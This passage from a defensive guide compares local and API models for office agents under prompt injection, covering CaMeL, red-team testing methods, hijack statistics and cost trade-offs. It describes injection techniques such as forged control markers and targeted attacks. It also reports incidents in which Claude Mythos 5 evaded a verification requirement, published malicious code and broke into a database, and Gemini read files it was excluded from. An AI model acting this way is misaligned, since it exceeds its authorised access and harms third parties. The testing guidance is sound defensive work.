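An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the reader, a second model with no tools. The reader returns an order number and an amount, which the interpreter stores without showing the planner. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone not entitled to see it. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, according to TechSpot.

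If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, only the model that reads the email receives it, and that model can't forward anything. The program has no code that forwards mail, and nothing in the email can add any.

The attacker can still influence the values. A hijacked reader could return a false amount that matches the order, and the program would send the approval. If the program paid whatever account number the invoice gave, the attacker could supply a different account. CaMeL can stop that only if the firm adds a policy that payments go to accounts in its own records. Without such policies, CaMeL protects better against data theft than against payment fraud.

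### CaMeL's results with strong and weak planners

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. It ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though all the optional policies were switched off.

Every attack that still succeeded did so at a handover between agents. In one case, the main agent copied website text containing an injection into its instructions to the Slack agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass such text separately as data, no attacks succeeded. A firm that links several agents needs the same separation, since protecting each agent individually leaves this gap.

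Those attacks were fixed, but CaMeL also did well in the adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues. Across five models, no attack succeeded on banking or Slack tasks, and at most about 5% succeeded on travel tasks. However, agents using CaMeL finished fewer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when no attack was present, combined across the three kinds of task. PromptGuard serves as a rough baseline because it interferes little with the agent.

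| Model | With PromptGuard | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.4% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |

CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program before it sees any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds a second invoice, it can change its plan, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output, so the operator must document it in advance.

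Stronger planners lose less performance under CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the most tasks with PromptGuard and lost the most with CaMeL, so a model that works well as an ordinary agent may still be poor at planning without seeing the data its plan will handle.

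A weak planner makes CaMeL less useful but not much less secure. GPT-4o-mini completed only about a quarter of its tasks, yet no attacks on it succeeded in the banking or Slack tests. This is encouraging for a firm that uses a small local model and can tolerate the failed tasks. Neither study included Gemma, Qwen or gpt-oss, so the firm would have to measure how many tasks its own model completes.

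For routine jobs, the firm can avoid the problem by having a programmer write the plan once. The invoice program above, for example, barely changes from one supplier to the next. The local model then only has to read, which is a much easier task. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that similarly recommends giving up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

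### Splitting work between a local model and an API

A firm can also use both local and cloud models. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) argues that AI systems should run locally by default and use the cloud only for tasks that need it. A firm can divide the work in several ways, but each still reveals some information to the provider.

One safeguard is to remove private details before each API call. A local model replaces names and account numbers with labels such as CLIENT_1, the frontier model works on the edited text, and the harness puts the real details back. The local model will miss some details. If it catches 99% of them and an email thread contains 50, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Even if it removes them all, a reader who knows the industry may recognise a merger from its size and date. Putting the details back also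 creates a risk, because an injection could cause the frontier model to write CLIENT_1 into a web address, and the harness could then fill in the real name and send it. The harness should therefore restore details only in text that an employee will see.

A second way is to use a frontier model as CaMeL's planner and a local model as its reader. This suits the two roles because planning is the harder job and the planner never sees the documents. The provider still receives the employee's request, which may itself be sensitive ("draft a dismissal letter for Anna Reid"), along with the names of tools and of any files it mentions. Error messages can leak more if the harness sends them back so the planner can try again. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles throughout, so their results don't show how well a mixed pair would work.

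The third is to route each task by sensitivity, keeping confidential work local and sending the rest to the API. The router will sometimes misclassify a task, and an agent may open a confidential file several steps after the task has gone to the provider. Routing by where the data are stored is safer than relying on a model to classify the request. Once a task has touched a confidential folder, it should stay local until it ends. If the local model is easier to hijack, routing gives the firm's most sensitive data to its most vulnerable model, so that model needs the tightest permissions.

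### A mixed design for code review

The security company SRLabs tried a version of the planner-and-reader split on code review, where clients often refuse to let their source code leave the building. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* describes how a cloud model wrote detailed review instructions using only metadata such as the file list and database structure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then read the code on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a cloud model merged the findings into a report.

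The table gives the number of security problems that each model reported in two applications, after removing duplicates for GLM-5.

| Model | Where it ran | Financial dashboard | Voting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Laptop | 49 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 17 | Not tested |

Nohl cautions that these raw counts include unconfirmed findings and don't show that the models are equally capable. Qwen made serious misjudgements. It rated public access to ballot results as a minor problem when GLM-5 rated it critical, and it approved a login check three times when GLM-5 found real flaws in it.

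Much of the local model's success came from the instructions. Splitting the review into focused steps raised Claude's count on the dashboard from 22 to 43 and Gemma's from 12 to 17. An office could use the same method to check invoices. It could give a frontier model a description of the form and ask it to write a procedure, then have a local model apply the procedure to the real invoices, so that the provider never sees them.

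SRLabs promises only that no source code leaves the machine. File names, the application's structure and the findings merged in the last step still go to the cloud. A list of unfixed vulnerabilities may be more useful to a thief than the code itself. A client who can't accept that risk would have to write the report locally, which the smaller models did less well. The experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't show whether text hidden in the code could have misled the reviewer.

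### When a more capable model does more harm

Some weak models start an attack but fail to finish it, and switching to a stronger model removes that accidental protection. A stronger model can also find ways to reach data that nobody thought to block, as Gemini did when it read the excluded files through the command line.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. No outsider had hijacked the models. The test instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because the environment was misconfigured. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a software package. It couldn't get the phone number that one email provider required, so it found a provider that didn't require one. It then uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, and used a password from one of them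 to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Training can therefore make a capable model less likely to take such actions, but a 30% rate is still far too high to rely on training alone.

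A firm comparing models has to consider both how often attackers succeed and how much damage they do each time. Suppose attackers hijack a frontier model a tenth as often as a local one, but do five times as much damage each time. Choosing the frontier model would still halve the expected damage. If they did twenty times as much damage each time, choosing it would double the expected damage. Narrow tools and isolation limit the damage with either model, and they matter more as the model improves. When the firm upgrades, it should retest the agent's permissions, because the new model may find a gap that the old one missed.

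## Testing both options and deciding, with a worked example

Published attack rates come from tests of agents with other tools and tasks. A firm can estimate its own risk more accurately by running the same assistant on a frontier API and on the local model it would use, and attacking both versions in the same way.

### Setting up a fair test

The test needs a copy of the assistant that can't do any harm, with an invented mailbox, invented client files and a mail server that stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them. The local and API versions get the same harness, tools, permissions, instructions and tasks. Each runs with the filters the firm would use in practice, and the local version uses the exact quantised file that would run in the office.

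The firm should test with its own harness, because the harness can change the results considerably. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a reimplementation of that benchmark, lists its results beside the original ones. GPT-4o completed about 69% of ordinary tasks in both versions, but attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original and 31.4% in the reimplementation. The two task sets may differ slightly, but a different harness seems able to change an agent's security without visibly affecting its ordinary work.

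About thirty tasks from the firm's recent work, with the names changed, are enough to start. A program should check the final state of the mailbox and files after each task, as AgentDojo does, because an injection that manipulates the agent could also manipulate a language model used as the judge.

The operator first runs every task without attacks. *Local models*, a guide from the makers of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, warns that a model may answer a short prompt but still fail at a full agent task. Some local models write their tool calls as plain text, which OpenClaw doesn't execute. Such a model completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so its low hijacking rate isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

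### Writing the attacks

Attacks written for the target find far more weaknesses than ready-made ones. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, American and British government testers developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then scored them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models resist attacks much better, but IterInject produced a similar jump against open-weight models from 2026.

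A small firm can copy this method. Someone who knows the business writes injections for half of the tasks, revises them until they work or a fixed time runs out, and then scores them on the other half. The tester spends the same number of hours attacking each model, then runs every attack against both. The set should include public attack strings and small changes to the real task, such as a different account number on an invoice.

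The test of the local version should include one extra kind of attack. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that some self-hosted model servers treat control markers typed in ordinary text as real ones, so an email could forge the start of a system instruction. OpenClaw strips these markers from outside content, but a firm's own harness may not.

The test should also include forbidden requests from employees and one attack that is certain to succeed, such as a scripted tool call that sends a file to a stranger. If the test doesn't report that attack, its detection is broken.

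### Counting hijacks and harm separately

The operator should record whether the agent started the attacker's task, whether it finished, and whether a control outside the model stopped it. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) ran six small open-weight models through the same 15 tasks, three times each, in an agent with no internet access. Some of the quarterly reports the models read contained hidden instructions.

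| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Hidden instructions followed | Unrequested emails to colleagues | Emails delivered outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1B | 18 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 17 of 18 | 3 of 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 18 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 7 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 18 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0 |

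The tool server accepted only addresses inside the company, so no model sent anything outside it. Qwen3.5-2B ignored every hidden instruction but tried 18 times to send company data outside because its users had asked it to, and the tool server blocked every attempt. Four of the models still sent colleagues a total of 47 emails that nobody had requested, so the controls did not prevent all harm.

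Twelve attempts are too few to rank these models. If the attempts were independent, a model with no hijackings in 12 could still have a true hijacking rate of up to 22% (at 95% confidence), so the difference between Qwen's zero and Ministral's one is not meaningful.

### Free tools and their gaps

Inspect, a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, can run the same tests on API and local models and log the results. Ready-made versions of AgentDojo and b3 exist for it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that analyses the results.

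| Tool | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs and logs the tests | Tasks and attacks for the firm's own work |
| AgentDojo for Inspect | Simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, scored with and without attacks | All but one attack wording; example defences; the government testers' stronger attacks |
| Public b3 set | Crowdsourced attacks on ten kinds of agent | The strongest attacks; tasks with several steps; ordinary task completion |
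| evalci | Error margins, paired comparisons and sample sizes | Any check that the attacks are realistic |

AgentDojo's office tasks are the best starting point for the staff assistant, because the operator can substitute the firm's own agent and add attacks. In b3, the operator can limit the test to indirect attacks, which arrive in documents and web pages. Inspect Evals' *b3* shows that one scoring method calls OpenAI's embedding service, so the full set doesn't run offline.

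A good result on either public set is only a minimum requirement, but a bad one is more informative because it means weak, widely known attacks work.

### What zero hijacks can prove

Suppose an agent withstands 300 independent attacks. If its true hijacking rate were 1%, the chance of no hijacks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. In general, if there are no hijacks in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

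Repeating the same attack does not give independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 attacks run ten times each. If every attack either always works or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit is about 10% (3/30). If the results of repeats are only partly correlated, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each attack is run and ρ is the correlation between those results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit is 5.5%. If no attack succeeds, ρ can't be estimated from the data, so it is more cautious to count attacks instead of trials.

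Ignoring this problem can make results look much more certain than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct error margin was three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Bazinska and colleagues calculated the margins for b3 by resampling repeated answers to a fixed set of attacks, so the margins don't account for how scores might differ with other attacks.

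Testing more attacks is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones more times. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance of the average score. Asking each question twice cuts it by only a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. A few repeats are still useful because a real attacker can resend an email. When CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

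The results behind that average also differed greatly between the five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. A firm should report each goal separately. Each result will be less certain, since 300 clean trials split evenly over three goals leave an upper limit of 3% for each.

### How many trials it takes to compare two models

Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes more trials than showing that one is fairly safe. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives the standard formula for the number of trials per model:

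n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true hijacking rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 trials per model.

| Hijacking rates to tell apart | Independent trials per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
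| 0.5% and 5% | 205 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |

The formula is rough when it predicts only one or two hijacks, as it does for the model with a 0.5% rate in the second row. The power.prop.test command in R, a free statistics program, does a similar calculation, as UVA StatLab shows.

In a few days of automated testing, a small office can detect a tenfold difference between two models, but probably not a twofold one. If the test can't distinguish them, the office should choose on other grounds, such as cost.

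Running the same attacks on both models lets the operator compare them attack by attack. Suppose 12 attacks hijack only the local agent, two hijack only the API agent, and the rest give the same result on both. If the models were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. McNemar's test calculates this probability, and evalci can run it from a table with one row per attack and model.

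### A worked example

The expected number of harmful hijackings a year is the number of malicious items the assistant reads in a year, times the hijacking rate (the share of those items that hijack it), times the share of hijackings that cause harm.

Every number in this example is invented. The staff assistant reads 400 malicious items a year. On an API, 0.5% of them hijack it, and half of those hijackings cause harm because the assistant has broad permissions. That gives 400 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 1 harmful event a year. On a local model, 5% of the items hijack it, but tight controls limit harm to 5% of hijackings. That gives 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 harmful event a year as well.

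The tie depends on giving only one version good controls. If the API version had the same controls, it would suffer 0.1 harmful events a year. The table compares all three arrangements on these further assumptions:

- A harmful hijacking costs $20,000.
- There is a 0.5% chance each year that the provider exposes the firm's data, at a cost of $400,000.
- The local model server has a serious unpatched flaw for 20 days a year. On each of those days there is a 0.02% chance of a break-in costing $100,000.
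- Security work takes 20, 60 and 160 hours a year in the three arrangements, at $60 an hour.

| Expected yearly cost | API, broad permissions | API, tight controls | Local, tight controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful hijackings | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Exposure at the provider | $2,000 | $2,000 | – |
| Patching delay | – | – | $400 |
| Staff time | $1,200 | $3,600 | $9,600 |
| Total | $23,200 | $7,600 | $30,000 |

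Tightening the API agent's controls saves $15,600 a year, more than twice the $6,800 difference between the other two arrangements. On these numbers, the firm should fix the permissions before deciding where to run the model. A real comparison would also include API fees, hardware and the value of better work, which the table leaves out.

### Where the choice flips

The next table changes one input at a time and shows when the local version becomes the cheaper one.

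| Input and starting value | Local beats the API with broad permissions if it is | Local beats the API with tight controls if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of exposure at the provider, 0.5% | Above 2.2% | Above 6.1% |
| API hijacking rate, 0.5% | Above 0.67% | Above 6.1% |
| Local hijacking rate, 5% | Below 3.3% | Never |
| Share of local hijackings that cause harm, 5% | Below 3.3% | Never |
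| Staff time for the local version, 160 hours | Below 47 hours | Never |

In this example, even a local model that nobody could hijack would be a worse choice than a well-controlled API agent, because its upkeep alone costs $10,000. The result would reverse only if the risk at the provider were much higher or the API model were much worse. That risk depends as much on the cost of an exposure as on its probability. If the probability stays at 0.5%, the local version becomes the better choice once an exposure would cost more than about $4.9 million, which is possible for a law firm handling a large merger.

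The flip points also determine how much testing the decision needs. The choice between the local version and the broadly permitted API agent depends on whether the API hijacking rate is below 0.67%, and showing that it is takes about 450 independent trials without a hijack. With tight controls, the threshold rises to 6.1%, and about 50 trials without a hijack are enough.

Test attacks are stronger than most malicious emails, so a hijacking rate of 5% in the test doesn't mean that 5% of all malicious emails will work. The yearly count and the rate have to describe the same kind of attack. If the firm expects only 20 attacks a year as strong as the ones in its test, the yearly count should be 20, not 400.

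Expected cost is also a poor guide to losses that would close the business. A 0.5% annual chance of losing $400,000 has an expected cost of $2,000 a year, but a firm with $300,000 in the bank might reasonably pay much more than $2,000 a year to avoid that risk.

### Choosing for four kinds of work

These defaults assume an office that can run a model of up to about 35 billion parameters. Its own test results should override them.

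| Work | Default | Main controls | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline work on trusted confidential files | Local model | No network access, no sending | Outsiders start writing some of the files, or the model does the work badly |
| Email and web work | Frontier API with strong results on indirect injections | Drafts only, narrow tools, web research in a separate session | A local model comes close in the firm's own test, or the provider's terms become unacceptable |
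| Coding with outside packages | Frontier API | A disposable machine with no passwords and restricted network access | Clients forbid sending out source code |
| Regulated data that may not leave | Local model, or a closed model installed on the premises if the firm is large enough | No sending without approval, and a separate tool-less model to read outside text | Legal advice that a provider may process the data under contract |

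"Trusted" in the first row describes who wrote the files. A contract from the other side in a deal is confidential but not trusted.

The last row is the hardest, because the controls have to make up for a model that may be easier to hijack. Mikhalev's results suggest that the controls can stop data from leaving even when the model has only 1 to 4 billion parameters.

A firm that chooses an API may still want a local model for security incidents. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* reports that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself to analyse more than 17,000 events after a break-in. The analysis took hours instead of days, and Hugging Face did not have to send stolen credentials outside the company.

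### How published advice compares

OpenClaw's advice is stricter than the table. OpenClaw advises against running older, smaller or weaker models in any agent that has tools or reads untrusted content, and recommends the best model of the latest generation. For users who must run a smaller model, it recommends read-only tools, a sandbox, little file access and strict allow-lists, with web search and browsing turned off unless they tightly control the inputs. It considers smaller models usually fine for chat with trusted input and no tools, which is close to the table's first row.

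The evidence OpenClaw cites doesn't fully support the rule. OpenClaw quotes success rates from the public competition for four closed models, none of which an office could run locally. The small Haiku 4.5 also did far better in that competition than the top-tier Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rule is still a sensible default for strangers' email, because hardly any published work tests laptop-sized models against strong indirect attacks.

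Other published advice points users towards small models. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models for OpenClaw by available memory, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 6-gigabyte graphics card to a 35-billion-parameter one on a DGX Spark. NVIDIA sells this hardware, and its table shows which models will run but doesn't assess whether they can safely read an inbox. An earlier version of OpenClaw's own guide, *Local models*, suggested at least two fully equipped Mac Studios or a comparable GPU machine, at $30,000 or more. The newer version offers managed setups that start at 8 gigabytes of memory.

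OpenClaw can also switch to a fallback model when a provider returns an error, which can undo the firm's choice between a local model and an API. If the main model is an API and the fallback is local, the weaker model handles the inbox during an outage. If the main model is local and the fallback is an API, an error on the office machine causes OpenClaw to send confidential text to the provider. A firm that chose a local model for privacy should have no API fallback.

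### Signs of a wrong choice

A first year without a harmful event is weak evidence that the firm chose well. Even if the true average is one such event a year, about 37% of years will have none.

Staff behaviour gives earlier warning. If employees paste client documents into public chatbots because the local assistant is too slow or makes too many mistakes, client data are still leaving the firm, through accounts it doesn't control. Late patches and unanswered alerts suggest that the firm has underestimated the work of running its own model. Widening the assistant's permissions to make it more useful is also a bad sign, because the low share of harmful hijackings in the calculation depended on limited permissions.

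With an API, the warning signs include repeated refusals of legitimate work, unacceptable changes to retention terms, and logs showing that confidential folders reach the provider despite a rule against it. Actual hijackings count against either choice, but the firm should check whether the permissions were the problem before it replaces the model.

### When to test again

The routine maintenance checks show when something has changed, and the table shows how much of the test to repeat.

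| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model, quantised file or chat template | The full test |
| New fallback model | The full test on the fallback |
| New model server, reasoning setting or provider filter | The ordinary tasks and a short attack test |
| New tool, permission or source of documents | Attacks that use it, then the harm calculation again |
| A published attack on the model | That attack and several variations, on both options |
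| A real hijacking or a near miss | The same content, on both options |
| No change for three months | The short test, with some new attacks |

A short test of 100 independent attacks can reliably detect only large changes. Suppose the hijacking rate was 1% in the full test and the firm investigates if it sees four or more hijacks in the short one. If the rate hasn't changed, this rule will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. It will catch a rise to 5% about three-quarters of the time, but a rise to 3% only about a third of the time.

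Before the first retest, the operator should run the short test twice on an unchanged agent. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses the same kind of check, comparing two samples from one model to see how much results vary when there is no real difference. If one run gives one hijack and the other gives three, then three hijacks in a later test are no reason to replace the model.
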